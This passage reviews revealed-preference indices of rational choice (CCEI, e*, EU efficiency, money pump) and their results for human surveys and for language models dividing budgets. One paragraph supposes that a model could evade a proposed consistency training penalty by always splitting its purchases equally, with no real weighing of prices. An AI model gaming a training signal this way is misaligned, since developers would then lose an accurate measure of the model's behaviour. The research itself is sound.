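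These steps do not require risk aversion, which changes the result for dataset B. The listed payoffs are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9, and the inequalities reduce to u(9) + u(1) > u(4) + u(2) > u(9) + u(0). Utilities of 0, 5, 6, 7 and 10 satisfy them, since 15 > 13 > 10. B therefore fits expected utility exactly and has an EU efficiency of 1, so its positive e* comes entirely from the assumption that utility is concave. The function that fits is odd, nearly flat between the listed payoffs and steep just below each one. Polisson and colleagues defend allowing such functions, arguing that concavity is convenient but not fundamental to the theory, so a rejection should count against expected utility alone. GRID can also impose risk aversion, in which case B's score falls below 1.

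The score for dataset A is 0.8. The reversed bundle (2, 4) has the same expected utility as (4, 2) under any utility function and costs 8 tokens instead of 10, so no function can score above 0.8. Logarithmic utility reaches 0.8 because it makes (2, 4) the cheapest bundle as good as (4, 2). It also gives 0.8 for dataset C.

A and C tie at 0.8, but their ordinary CCEIs differ. C already scores 0.8 when any utility function is allowed, so requiring expected utility doesn't lower its score, whereas A drops from 1 to 0.8. Dembo and colleagues use the index because it puts successively stricter theories on one scale, showing how much each added requirement lowers the score.

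EU efficiency also falls only slightly after a small slip. The slip from (10, 10) to (9.6, 10.1) at prices (1, 4) raises e* from 0 to 3 but lowers EU efficiency only to 0.97, because the reversed bundle would have cost 48.5 tokens instead of 50. Echenique and colleagues still prefer their own measure, because it specifies an error that could have produced the choices. In experimental data, they found that the two measures were similar but distinct, and that risk aversion did not explain the difference.

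GRID is harder to apply when the researcher doesn't know the probabilities the agent assigns to states, because these multiply the unknown utilities and make the inequalities nonlinear. With two states, a researcher can try each probability from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 and solve 99 linear problems. More states can require much more computation.

### The gap between tastes and prices

De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, start from the condition that also underlies e*: at a best choice, the marginal rate of substitution equals the price ratio. Economists call this a first-order condition. The first-order-condition index is the smallest ε for which some utility function in a given class satisfies

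1 − ε ≤ (marginal rate of substitution) / (price ratio) ≤ 1/(1 − ε)

in every choice and for every pair of claims. If the class is risk-averse expected utility with announced probabilities, the index equals e*/(1 + e*). It is 0.5 for A, 0.293 for B and 0.5 for C, and it always ranks agents in the same order as e*.

The rescaled number is the share of a given-up claim that the agent could recover for free. If the agent of dataset A is risk-neutral, it values a heads claim and a tails claim equally. It could then give up one heads claim, saving 2 tokens, and buy a tails claim for 1 token without becoming worse off. The remaining token would buy half a heads claim, so the agent would recover 0.5 of what it gave up.

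De Clippel and Rozen also explain why the index compares ratios. Doubling every price leaves a budget unchanged, and so does selling milk by the quart at a quarter of the gallon price. Both changes alter the ordinary distance between the list of prices and the list of marginal utilities, and the second also alters the angle between them. For two goods, if such relabelling must not matter and some mild regularity conditions hold, the only way to rank discrepancies is by the price ratio divided by the ratio of marginal utilities, or the reverse, whichever is larger. These axioms do not determine how to combine discrepancies from several choices. De Clippel and Rozen follow Afriat and use the largest.

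The index can also be computed for other classes of utility function. If we allow any increasing function that gives convex preferences (a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either), A and B score 0 and C still scores 0.5. C's two choices contradict each other unless the agent treats both claims as equally expensive, although one costs twice as much.

For any class, the index is at least 1 minus the CCEI for that class. A small departure from the first-order conditions therefore guarantees a small budget adjustment, but the reverse is not true. For example, the slip to (9.6, 10.1) has an index of 0.75, although the budget needs to shrink by only 3 per cent. In an experiment on 1,182 Dutch adults, de Clippel and Rozen found that, with general utility functions allowed, the index exceeded 1 minus the CCEI for over 75 per cent of them. For 15 per cent of all pairs of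 people, the two measures differed on which person was more rational.

### Ratios of payoffs and a training penalty

Andrews wants a score that could help train an AI model, but e* is awkward for this purpose. The chosen quantities affect e* only through their order, so if a training method improves a model in small steps, each step would usually leave the score unchanged.

Andrews's payoff-ratio index E relaxes SARSEU, the exact axiom for subjective expected utility. SARSEU requires the product of price ratios to be at most 1 for every list of payoff pairs (a, b) that has a > b in each pair and is balanced across choices and states. Andrews keeps this limit but counts a pair only if e · a > b, so lowering e excludes pairs of similar payoffs first. E is the largest e between 0 and 1 at which the dataset passes.

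In dataset A, no list of pairs satisfies the balance condition for states, so E is 1, as it should be for an agent free to choose its own beliefs. In B, the pairs (9, 4) and (2, 1) have a price product of 2 and violate the axiom. Their payoff ratios are 4/9 and 1/2. Lowering e to 0.5 removes the pair (2, 1) and leaves no violation, so E is 0.5. E is also 0.5 in C, because each violating pair compares a payoff of 4 with a payoff of 2.

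For larger datasets a linear program replaces the search through lists. At a given e, it assigns a non-negative weight z(a, b) to every pair that still counts. The weights must add up to at most 1, and the total weight on the left must equal the total on the right for each choice and each state. Subject to these limits, the program maximises

Σ z(a, b) · [log p(a) − log p(b)],

where p(a) is the price at which the agent bought payoff a. A positive maximum means that the dataset fails at level e. The best weights can always be fractions, and multiplying them by a common denominator gives the number of times each pair appears in a violating list. For B at any e just above 0.5, weights of one half on (9, 4) and on (2, 1) give ½ log 2, or 0.347. Because E must equal either 1 or one of the ratios between two payoffs, a computer only has to search a finite list of candidates.

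At fixed prices, E changes continuously with the payoffs as long as they are all positive, whereas e* does not depend on how large the misplaced payoffs are. If the bundles in C are replaced with (4, 3.9) and (3.9, 4), for example, E rises from 0.5 to 0.975, while e* stays at 1 and drops to 0 only when the payoffs are exactly equal. E also depends on whether the price difference went the wrong way, but not on its size. If the prices in C were (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), the agent would be overpaying by very little and e* would be 0.01, but E would still be 0.5.

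Andrews proposes generating many artificial choice problems, collecting a model's answers and computing a penalty such as 1 − E or 1 − CCEI. For stated probabilities, the penalty is the profit per unit staked that an opponent could guarantee by betting against them. Developers could report these numbers as test results or add them to the objective that training minimises. Neither use needs human ratings or correct answers, since the penalties depend only on whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. Andrews suggests giving the model one fixed role within each batch, such as an investor, and describing the same problem in several ways so that inconsistency caused by wording also counts. A second model could search for problems on which the first is likely to fail.

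The proposal includes no training experiment. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model may have terrible beliefs or goals, so developers would still need other training signals. A model could also easily avoid the penalty by always buying equal numbers of every claim, whatever the prices, which gives an E of 1. This behaviour is consistent with an extremely cautious utility function, but a model could learn it as a fixed habit without weighing anything.

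### Money, discarded choices and better options

The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced in 2011, measures how much a trader could earn from an agent's revealed-preference cycle, as a share of the agent's spending. In dataset C, the trader buys (4, 2) for 8 tokens at prices (1, 2) and sells it to the agent for 10 at prices (2, 1). The trader then buys (2, 4) for 8 at prices (2, 1) and sells it to the agent for 10 at prices (1, 2). The profit is 4 tokens on the agent's spending of 20, so the index is 0.2. Datasets A and B contain no cycle and score 0, although A's agent bought more of the more expensive of two equally likely claims. Long datasets can contain many cycles, so the index needs a rule for combining them.

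Hal Varian's 1990 index lets each budget shrink by a different amount. Cutting one of C's two budgets by 20 per cent is enough to break its cycle, so the average cut is 10 per cent, whereas the CCEI cuts both budgets. The Houtman–Maks index (1985) is the smallest number of choices one must discard to make the rest consistent, which is 1 for C.

Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester's swaps index (2015) measures how many better options the agent passed over. One counts these options when the menu is finite and measures the area they cover when the agent chooses from a budget. If C's agent prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4), then when it chose (2, 4) it could have afforded (4, 2) and some bundles with more of both claims than (4, 2). The better bundles therefore cover an area of at least 1, or 4 per cent of that budget. Echenique and colleagues point out that the original method does not carry over directly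 to expected utility and budgets, because it works by examining a finite number of preferences one at a time.

Varian's index and the Houtman–Maks index are much harder to compute than the CCEI, because computing them requires searching through combinations of choices to adjust or discard, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of choices. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, used mixed-integer programming, a slower method related to linear programming, to calculate both indices for the drinks purchases of 267 American households. Varian's index ranked the households much as the CCEI did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation between the CCEI and the Houtman–Maks index was only 0.44.

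| Measure | What it counts as the error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI (best 1) | Share of every budget, any utility function | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| EU efficiency (best 1) | Share of every budget, expected utility only | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| e* (best 0) | Misjudged beliefs, prices or utilities | 1 | 0.414 | 1 |
| First-order-condition index (best 0) | The same, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.5 |
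| E (best 1) | Ratio between misplaced payoffs, own beliefs allowed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Money pump index (best 0) | A trader's profit as a share of spending | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Varian's index, average cut (best 0) | Share of each budget separately | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Houtman–Maks index (best 0) | Discarded choices | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swaps index (best 0) | Area of better bundles passed over | 0 | 0 | 1 |

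The rows for e*, the first-order-condition index and E assume risk aversion; the EU efficiency row does not.

### The dispute over what the CCEI means

Researchers use the CCEI far more than any other measure, but its critics doubt that a higher score means a more rational agent. Echenique imagines agents who switch between two sets of tastes. Alice acts on the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two. Alice is much more stable, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst conflict and not on how often it occurs. The Houtman–Maks index distinguishes them because it counts the choices that must be discarded, which are one of Alice's ten and five of Bob's.

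In another of Echenique's examples, the CCEI ranks agents in the wrong order. An agent chooses among four goods, and its two selves spend on different pairs. If each self splits its money evenly between its two goods, the CCEI is 0.42. As each self concentrates on a single good, the selves' spending patterns move further apart, but the CCEI rises towards 0.5. The money moves towards goods whose prices differ less between the two periods, so the measured conflict is smaller. Changing how the index combines choices does not help, because both budgets need the same cut.

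Echenique also objects to reading differences in the score as amounts of rationality. In this example, a rise of 0.05 corresponds to different changes in taste at different points on the scale. There is also no principled threshold for a good score. Varian suggested 0.95, by analogy with statistical significance, but admitted his reason was sentimental. Comparing the agent with one that chooses at random does not always correct for the budgets. Echenique describes two experiments with three goods that are identical except for which good is cheap in the second choice. Random choosers perform equally well in both, but the same change of tastes gives a CCEI of about 0.2 in one and no violation in the other.

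Polisson and Quah reply that the index has a clear interpretation as a measure of how far the agent's worst choice was from the cheapest way to reach the same utility. This also answers the complaint that an agent could often save more by swapping its bundles between periods. Someone who buys more food during a festival, when prices are high, could save money by feasting at another time, but it is not irrational to want to feast during the festival. Polisson and Quah add that the same interpretation works for narrower classes of utility function, including expected utility. Their defence establishes what a score of 0.8 means in a single dataset, but it does not show that Alice and Bob are equally rational, because that claim is about the agents' stability rather than their costs.

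Paweł Dziewulski offers a psychological interpretation based on the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation* (Dziewulski, 2022) describes agents who may choose an option whose utility is slightly below the best available. For the CCEI, suppose an agent reliably recognises an improvement only when all quantities grow by at least some common factor. A score of 0.8 corresponds to a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25. In dataset C, enlarging the rejected bundle (2, 4) by 25 per cent gives (2.5, 5), which costs exactly the 10 tokens available, so any larger proportional increase would have exceeded the budget. Dziewulski does not claim that imprecise perception explains every violation.

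The cost and perception readings give the same number when budget lines are straight. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) shows that they differ when prices change partway along a budget, as after-tax wages do under tax bands. As the budget shrinks, the point where the price changes moves under the perception reading but stays fixed under the cost reading. The first-order-condition index avoids this ambiguity because it uses only the price ratio at the chosen bundle.

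### Two properties that conflict

Chen and colleagues prove that no index for general utility maximisation has two properties that seem reasonable to want: it gives a perfect score only to consistent data, and it never jumps when the data change slightly. Suppose an agent with 12 tokens buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). The second bundle would have cost 9 tokens in the first choice, and the first would have cost exactly 12 in the second, so the choices violate GARP. If the agent had bought even slightly more of the second good in the first choice, still spending all 12 tokens, the first bundle would have been unaffordable in the second choice and there would be no violation.

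A continuous index must therefore give the original data a perfect score, as the CCEI, Varian's index and the swaps index do. The Houtman–Maks and money pump indices detect the violation but are discontinuous. In this example the money pump index is 3/24 = 0.125 and drops to 0 after even the smallest such move.

The conflict disappears for risk-averse expected utility, whether or not the probabilities are given. If datasets that fit this theory converge to a limit, the limit fits it too, so datasets that fit cannot come arbitrarily close to one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues prove that the distance from a dataset to the nearest one that fits is therefore both accurate and continuous. They use this distance to show that such an index exists, but do not calculate it. An index of expected utility therefore need not jump as e* does.

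### Choosing between them

A user must first decide which theory the agent should satisfy. The choices in Dataset A are clearly mistaken if the agent knows that the coin is fair, but not if it may hold its own beliefs. The choices in Dataset B are inconsistent only if the agent must be risk-averse. No formula can settle these questions, and if an index is based on a particular answer, its scores will depend on that answer.

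The choice of unit depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who will bear the cost of an agent's decisions has reason to prefer EU efficiency, by which a mistake costing 3 per cent of the budget is small. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can use probabilities and prices correctly will learn more from e* or its rescaled form, as long as a few careless answers do not determine the result. Averages and counts of discarded choices show whether errors are frequent, while a worst-case index does not. For training, it is more important that a score responds to small improvements than that it detects every borderline violation.

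Echenique recommends reporting several measures, along with the weaknesses of each. This is practical for an AI system because one set of budget choices is enough to calculate all of them. As with e*, every system compared needs to face the same budgets.

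## What the measures show about people

Most of the evidence on e* in real choices comes from three surveys that Echenique and colleagues reanalysed. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published one on Dutch adults in 2014, and Leandro Carvalho and co-authors published two on American adults in 2016 and 2019. All three used the same task. The person clicked on a point on an on-screen budget line to divide the income between two accounts. The computer then picked one of the accounts with equal probability, and the person received whatever was in it. Each person faced 25 budgets and had to spend the whole income each time.

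| Survey | People | Who faced which budgets | Mean e* | Median e* | Correlation of e* with CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2014 | 1,182 | A separate random set for each person | 3.03 | 2.73 | −0.18 |
| United States, 2016 | 1,119 | The same set for everyone | 2.48 | 2.53 | −0.12 |
| United States, 2019 | 1,423 | One of several prepared sets | 2.49 | 2.08 | −0.35 |

Only five of the 3,724 people made choices that fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly. If the errors were in beliefs, a person with an e* of 2.73 acted in at least one choice as if one of two accounts had a 79 per cent chance of paying out, when both were equally likely to pay.

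Risk-seeking does not seem to explain these scores. Someone who always sought risk would have put everything into one account on all 25 budgets. Nobody did this, and about 76 per cent of people never put everything into one account. This check does not rule out that some people seek risk over some payoffs and avoid it over others.

### What drives a high score

The CCEI is a poor predictor of e*. The correlations in the table are negative, as expected since the best score is 1 on the CCEI and 0 on e*, but they are weak. Among people with a perfect CCEI, e* varies as much as it does in the whole sample.

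Dominance violations account for much of the difference. On average, people bought more of the more expensive claim on six to nine of their 25 budgets. Every such choice means that e* is at least the ratio of the higher price to the lower, minus 1, but it need not affect the CCEI. For example, someone who always puts everything into the first account has a CCEI of 1, because their choices are consistent with caring only about that account, but they violate dominance whenever that account is the more expensive one. In all three surveys, the CCEI was lowest among people with a moderate number of violations and rose again among those with the most.

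The response to prices shows a similar pattern. For each person, Echenique and colleagues correlated the relative amounts bought with the relative prices. The correlation is strongly negative for someone who buys less of a claim as its price rises, and near zero for someone who ignores prices. People with a low e* tended to have strongly negative correlations, and those with a high e* tended to ignore prices. The CCEI changed steadily with the price response only among people whose purchases clearly fell as prices rose.

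Simulated agents that picked points at random on the budget lines had worse e* scores than people, but those that picked at random while avoiding dominated bundles had substantially better scores. A typical human e* is therefore mostly a sign that the person bought more of the expensive claim at least once on a steep budget, and is weak evidence about subtler inconsistencies in attitudes to risk. In the 2016 American survey, 172 people, or 15 per cent, had exactly the same e* of 3.59, which is the minimum for anyone who violated dominance on one particular budget, where one claim cost 4.59 times as much as the other.

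In all three surveys, e* was lower on average among younger people and people in work. It was also lower among those who did better on tests of reasoning and mental control. More surprisingly, people with a low e* also tended to have lower estimated risk aversion. This may be because cautious people buy nearly equal amounts of both claims, so a small slip can leave them with more of the expensive one.

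### When e* and EU efficiency disagree

EU efficiency, the version of the CCEI that allows only expected-utility functions, does register dominance violations, but it still ranks many people differently from e*. One person in the 2016 survey always chose points close to an equal split, but often with slightly more of the expensive claim. That person's e* is large, but their EU efficiency rounds to 1 because each mistake cost almost nothing.

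Two people in the same survey showed the opposite combination, close to expected utility by e* but far from it by EU efficiency. They made a few dominated choices but generally bought less of a claim when its price rose. For example, if someone with 30 tokens faces prices of 1.5 and 1 and spends everything on the more expensive claim, they get 20 of it. The prices differ by a factor of only 1.5, so e* is 0.5, far better than the survey's median of 2.53. But buying 20 of the other claim would have given the same chances of the same payoffs for 20 tokens instead of 30, so EU efficiency is 0.67, worse than the median of 0.73.

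Such cases are uncommon. Only 35 people across the three surveys were in the best quarter of their sample by e* and the worst quarter by EU efficiency. Many more had high EU efficiency and poor e*, and some of them may be expected-utility maximisers who are not averse to risk.

### Could people have misread the prices?

Echenique and colleagues also ask whether misread prices could explain an e* as large as 2 or 3. They statistically test the hypothesis that a person maximises expected utility perfectly but perceives each price with a random error. This hypothesis would fit any choices if the errors were large enough, so the test needs a limit on how large the errors can plausibly be.

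They set the limit by asking how much error a person could fail to notice. Misreading makes the perceived prices more spread out than the real ones. Imagine the person trying to tell from a sample of prices which of the two spreads it came from. The person can go wrong by seeing extra spread that is not there or by missing extra spread that is. If the probabilities of these two mistakes add up to nearly 1, the spreads are almost impossible to tell apart, and if the sum is near 0, they are easy to tell apart. Choosing a value for each probability fixes the variance of the errors. The rest of the test is mechanical:

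1. Simulate many sets of price errors with that variance.
2. In each set, record the largest ratio between the errors on two prices in the same choice.
3. Find a critical value that this ratio rarely exceeds.
4. Reject the hypothesis for anyone whose e* is above the critical value.

The last step works because the person's errors must have been at least as large as e*. When the two probabilities added up to 0.7, the highest total reported, the test rejected expected utility with misread prices for between 5 and 30 per cent of the Dutch sample, depending on how the total was split. The highest rejection rates in the American surveys were 11 per cent in 2016 and 21 per cent in 2019. For most people, then, the test cannot rule out expected utility with misread prices.

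This is weak evidence that people maximise expected utility. As Echenique and colleagues acknowledge, the results are very sensitive to the assumed variance, and larger assumed errors always mean fewer rejections. The steepest budget also puts a ceiling on e*, so if the critical value is above that ceiling, no pattern of choices can fail the test. Because the test uses only the largest error, it ignores how often people went wrong. A risk-averse maximiser who made six to nine dominated choices must have failed to see which claim was cheaper on at least a quarter of the budgets.

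### When people do not know the odds

All participants in the three surveys knew that the accounts were equally likely. The three-state experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed was published by David Ahn and colleagues in 2014. Its participants knew that state 2 had a probability of one third, but not how the other two thirds were split between states 1 and 3.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that people in such situations avoid bets with unknown odds, a tendency now called ambiguity aversion. Suppose claims on states 1, 2 and 3 cost 1, 2 and 3 tokens, and someone buys 4, 6 and 2 of them. Buying more claims on state 2 than on state 1, at twice the price, makes sense only if state 1 has a probability below one third. If the prices of claims 1 and 3 are then swapped and the person swaps the quantities too, the same reasoning implies that state 3 also has a probability below one third. But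 the two probabilities must add up to two thirds, so no single set of beliefs fits both choices. The CCEI is still 1, because neither bundle was affordable when the person chose the other.

Dembo and colleagues scored the choices against increasingly strict theories, using versions of the CCEI. Under the broadest theory consistent with the known odds, which treats states 1 and 3 alike and allows for ambiguity aversion, 68 per cent of people scored above 0.9. The share fell to 45 per cent when people had to treat all states as equally likely and respect dominance, and to 29 per cent when they also had to maximise expected utility. Allowing other beliefs about states 1 and 3 did not noticeably improve the fit.

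A low EU efficiency can therefore come from a consistent policy. One participant nearly always bought almost equal amounts of the claims on states 1 and 3, which removes exposure to the unknown odds. This person had a CCEI of 0.943 but an EU efficiency of 0.660. Adding one parameter to expected utility, an extra weight on the worse of the two uncertain payoffs, raised the score to 0.852. A more flexible theory always fits at least as well, so Dembo and colleagues compared people with simulated agents whose departures from the equal-odds theory had no pattern. Allowing for ambiguity aversion improved the fit more for the people than for the simulated agents.

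In a matching experiment, 168 other people knew that all three states were equally likely. The distributions of the CCEI and of EU efficiency were statistically indistinguishable between the two groups, so hiding some of the odds did not make choices more erratic. There was much less for rival theories to explain in the group that knew the odds. Most of that group's shortfall came from inconsistent or dominated choices, and also requiring expected utility increased the shortfall by only about a fifth. Violations of independence like those in Allais's example therefore explain only a small part of this group's departure from expected utility.

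### Whether people keep their scores

If these scores measure a lasting trait, a person should get a similar score when tested again. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) checked this for the CCEI and the Houtman–Maks index in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*. They report reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By a common convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good.

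Their participants divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. When 148 people made 40 such choices twice in one session, the reliability of the CCEI was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen presented the choices. For 97 of them who returned about five months later, it was 0.51. The researchers also split existing datasets in half and compared the halves. Reliability was 0.50 in the Dutch survey and 0.41 in the experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed.

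Low reliability can mean that the measurements are noisy or that people differ very little. Nitsch and colleagues favour the second explanation. Letting participants revise their choices did not raise reliability, and in tests with at least 20 choices each person's scores varied fairly little. Most people were highly consistent, so there were few differences to detect. The group's average score predicted a person's next score better than that person's previous score did.

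Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, attribute more of the instability to noise. They tested 845 American adults twice, three years apart, on 25 departures from standard economic theory, including violations of GARP. Averaged over all 25 biases, the correlation between people's ranks in the two rounds was 0.33, rising to about 0.80 when they used each person's other biases to correct for measurement error. These averages do not establish how stable GARP scores are. The two findings may also be compatible, because Stango and Zinman's GARP test had only 11 budgets, and Nitsch and colleagues found more measurement error in tests with fewer than 20 choices.

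Scores carry over even less from one setting to another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 supermarket customers in China 22 budget choices between two equally likely accounts, and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. The CCEIs from the two settings were uncorrelated. The result was the same for three other measures of consistency and for EU efficiency in the budget task. Among 302 other customers who did three experimental tasks, the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41.

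None of these studies retested e*. Its sensitivity to small slips is a reason to expect it to be less stable than the CCEI.

### Reading a score

A score depends on the budgets as well as on the person. Stango and Zinman's GARP test used the same task as the Dutch survey but with 11 budgets instead of 25, and the average shortfall in the CCEI was 0.05 instead of 0.12. They show in their appendix that people did not become less consistent as the task went on. A longer test gives choices more opportunities to conflict. Likewise, e* can only stay the same or rise when a researcher adds choices to a dataset.

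Similar scores can also mean different things. The supermarket customers had an average CCEI of 0.941 in the budget task and 0.946 in their shopping. Chen and colleagues then shuffled the shares of spending among each person's budgets 10,000 times, and counted the person as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled datasets scored higher than the real one. By this standard, 77 per cent were approximate maximisers in the budget task but only 23 per cent were in the supermarket.

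The slopes of the budgets matter most for e*, so the higher mean in the Dutch survey is not evidence that Dutch people are further from expected utility than Americans. Even within that survey, two people's scores are not strictly comparable, because each person faced a different random set of budgets. Averages over large groups in that survey are safer to compare, because differences between the random budgets tend to even out. In the 2016 American survey, everyone faced the same budgets, so a difference between two participants' scores does reflect their choices, although a single click may account for it.

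## Language models given budgets to divide

In 2023, economists began giving language models the task that the Dutch and American surveys had given to people. Instead of clicking on a graph, the model reads a prompt that gives it 100 points to divide between two options and states what one point yields in each. The researcher then converts the answers into prices and bundles. For example, if a point invested in asset A returns $0.90 when A pays out, receiving $1 in that case costs 1.11 points. The remaining calculations are the same as for a person.

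### GPT-3.5 in four domains

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The prompt told it to act as a human decision maker and choose the solutions it liked most. The model divided budgets between two options in each of four domains, which were two risky assets, one of which would pay out; money today or in a month; money for oneself or for a stranger; and meat or tomatoes. The researchers collected 100 datasets of 25 budgets each in every domain, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, set to 0. They also recruited 347 Americans and randomly assigned them to the standard task or one of two altered versions.

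| Domain | People, standard task | GPT-3.5, standard task | GPT-3.5, prices reversed | GPT-3.5, 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Giving | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The table gives the mean CCEI. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 had a higher mean than people in every domain, and between 81 and 95 of its 100 datasets in each domain satisfied GARP exactly. The budgets were strict enough to detect inconsistent choices, since 99.9 per cent of simulated agents that chose at random violated GARP. GPT-3.5 also bought less of an option when its price rose. For the risky assets, the rank correlation between relative prices and relative amounts averaged −0.984, compared with −0.826 for people.

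Two changes in presentation undid much of this. In one, Chen and colleagues stated prices as the points needed for one unit instead of the units that one point would buy. The budgets stayed the same, but the correlation for the risky assets went to −0.053, so the model had almost stopped responding to prices. In the other, the model picked from 11 bundles on the budget line. People's scores also fell under these changes, but by less. Raising the temperature made no clear difference to the CCEI, although 4.7 per cent of the answers were unusable at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8 per cent at 1. Telling the model to act as a person of a particular sex, age, education or ethnicity made no difference either.

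Chen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar tasks the model falls back on patterns common in its training text, such as splitting points equally when prices are reversed and putting everything on one option when given a list. The low scores must come from a mixture of habits, because equal splitting alone would not produce them. An agent that always puts 50 points on each option behaves exactly like one with logarithmic utility, so its CCEI is 1.

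GPT-3.5 could, however, have achieved its high scores by dividing its points in proportion to the yields, so that yields of 0.9 and 0.6 lead to 60 and 40 points. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to the pooled answers in each domain. It has a weight for the relative importance of the two options (in the risk domain, of the better and the worse payoff) and an exponent for how quickly extra units lose value. An agent that follows the proportional rule has a weight and an exponent of exactly one half. GPT-3.5's weight was between 0.501 and 0.512 and its exponent between 0.466 and 0.520 in all four domains, while people's exponents ranged from 0.330 to 0.981. GPT-3.5 may therefore have applied much the same arithmetic to the numbers in the prompt whether they concerned tomatoes or a stranger's income. Pooled estimates cannot establish this, but a CCEI of 1 is consistent with it, because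 an agent that follows this rule is a perfect utility maximiser.

### Other models and assigned roles

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and giving tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They again collected 100 datasets of 25 budgets per model and domain, and used each model's default temperature, which ranged from 0.3 to 1. The prompts included a worked example and comprehension questions, and the models could see their own earlier answers.

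| Model | Mean CCEI, risk | Mean CCEI, giving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |

The researchers discarded an answer if the model refused, broke the required format or allocated points that did not add up to 100, and kept asking until they had 25 valid answers. This procedure would make a model that often failed look better than it was, but only one of the 800 datasets, from Llama, contained any invalid answers. Of 12 published experiments on language models that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only four reported the proportion of invalid answers.

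All four models scored significantly higher than 100 simulated agents that chose at random, but in the risk task Llama did worse than the people in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Putting all 25 budgets into one prompt lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen but not those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Llama and Qwen also scored lower when they had to pick from 21 listed allocations. Reversing the way prices were stated had made GPT-3.5 almost ignore them. Wang and colleagues did not test this change, so it is unclear whether later models have the same weakness.

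They also assigned the models 14 different personas, including occupations, and none significantly changed any model's CCEI. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports that specialist roles lowered the CCEI of OpenAI's o1-mini. Wen used system instructions to make the model a basic agent, a biotechnology expert or an economist, and ran each role 100 times on 25 budgets of 100 points. The basic agent's mean CCEI was 0.916 in one set of runs and 0.850 in another. The economist scored 0.298 and the biotechnology expert 0.127. Wen argues that specialised agents prioritise professional concerns such as safety at the expense of overall consistency.

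These numbers are hard to accept. Wen counts 88 GARP violations for the biotechnology expert. If that count refers to the 100 runs, 12 runs satisfied GARP and had a CCEI of 1, so the other 88 must have averaged about 0.008 to give the mean of 0.127. A score that low is possible only if the price of some product changed more than a hundredfold between rounds. Wen also gives GPT a CCEI of 0.873 with three violations and attributes both figures to Chen and colleagues, whose lowest mean in the standard task was 0.997. Three violations in 100 runs could not bring the mean below 0.97. Until someone reproduces the result, the null finding for four models and 14 personas is better evidence on the effect of roles.

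### Moral questions with a budget

A budget can apply to survey answers instead of money or goods. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) asked 39 models to rate their agreement with five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, in whole numbers from 0 to 5. Each round set a starting point, such as 0 on every statement, and a price for each step away from it. The price was 2 per step for one statement and 1 per step for the others, and the prices of all the steps taken had to add up to 12. Starting from 0, answers of 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1 meet this condition if the first statement has the price of 2. The model saw 100 randomly drawn combinations that met the condition and chose the one that best fitted its preferences. There were 160 rounds, one for each pairing of 32 starting points with five price lists.

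The CCEIs ranged from 0.167 to 0.417, far below those in the other experiments. Seror warns against taking them at face value, because the 100 combinations on offer may not include the one a consistent agent would have picked, so even a consistent agent can violate GARP. To allow for this, Seror generated 1,000 random datasets for each model by drawing options from the same lists, and checked how many scored at least as high as the model's own.

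Two models, Claude 3 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored higher than at least 99 per cent of their random datasets. Another five scored higher than at least 95 per cent. About two of the 39 models would meet the 95 per cent standard by chance, so seven is evidence of some consistency, but not much. Most of the models were indistinguishable from random choosers. Larger models did not seem to do better. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 met the 95 per cent standard, while the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored lower than 88 per cent of its random datasets. Some models chose the first option every time, and a Mistral model included a note with one answer saying that the selection was random.

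The experiment tests only GARP. It involves no states or probabilities, so it provides no evidence about expected utility. However, its results make it less likely that the near-perfect CCEIs in the simpler tasks reflect a general ability to choose consistently. Those tasks had only two options, and a model could score perfectly by applying a simple rule to the numbers in the prompt.

### The perturbation distance for GPT-4

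One experiment does go beyond the CCEI. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo 100 points to invest in two assets, exactly one of which would pay out, each with a 50 per cent chance. They drew 25 pairs of returns at random, between $0.10 and $1 per point, and used the same pairs throughout, with a temperature of 0.5. The prompts came in three versions:

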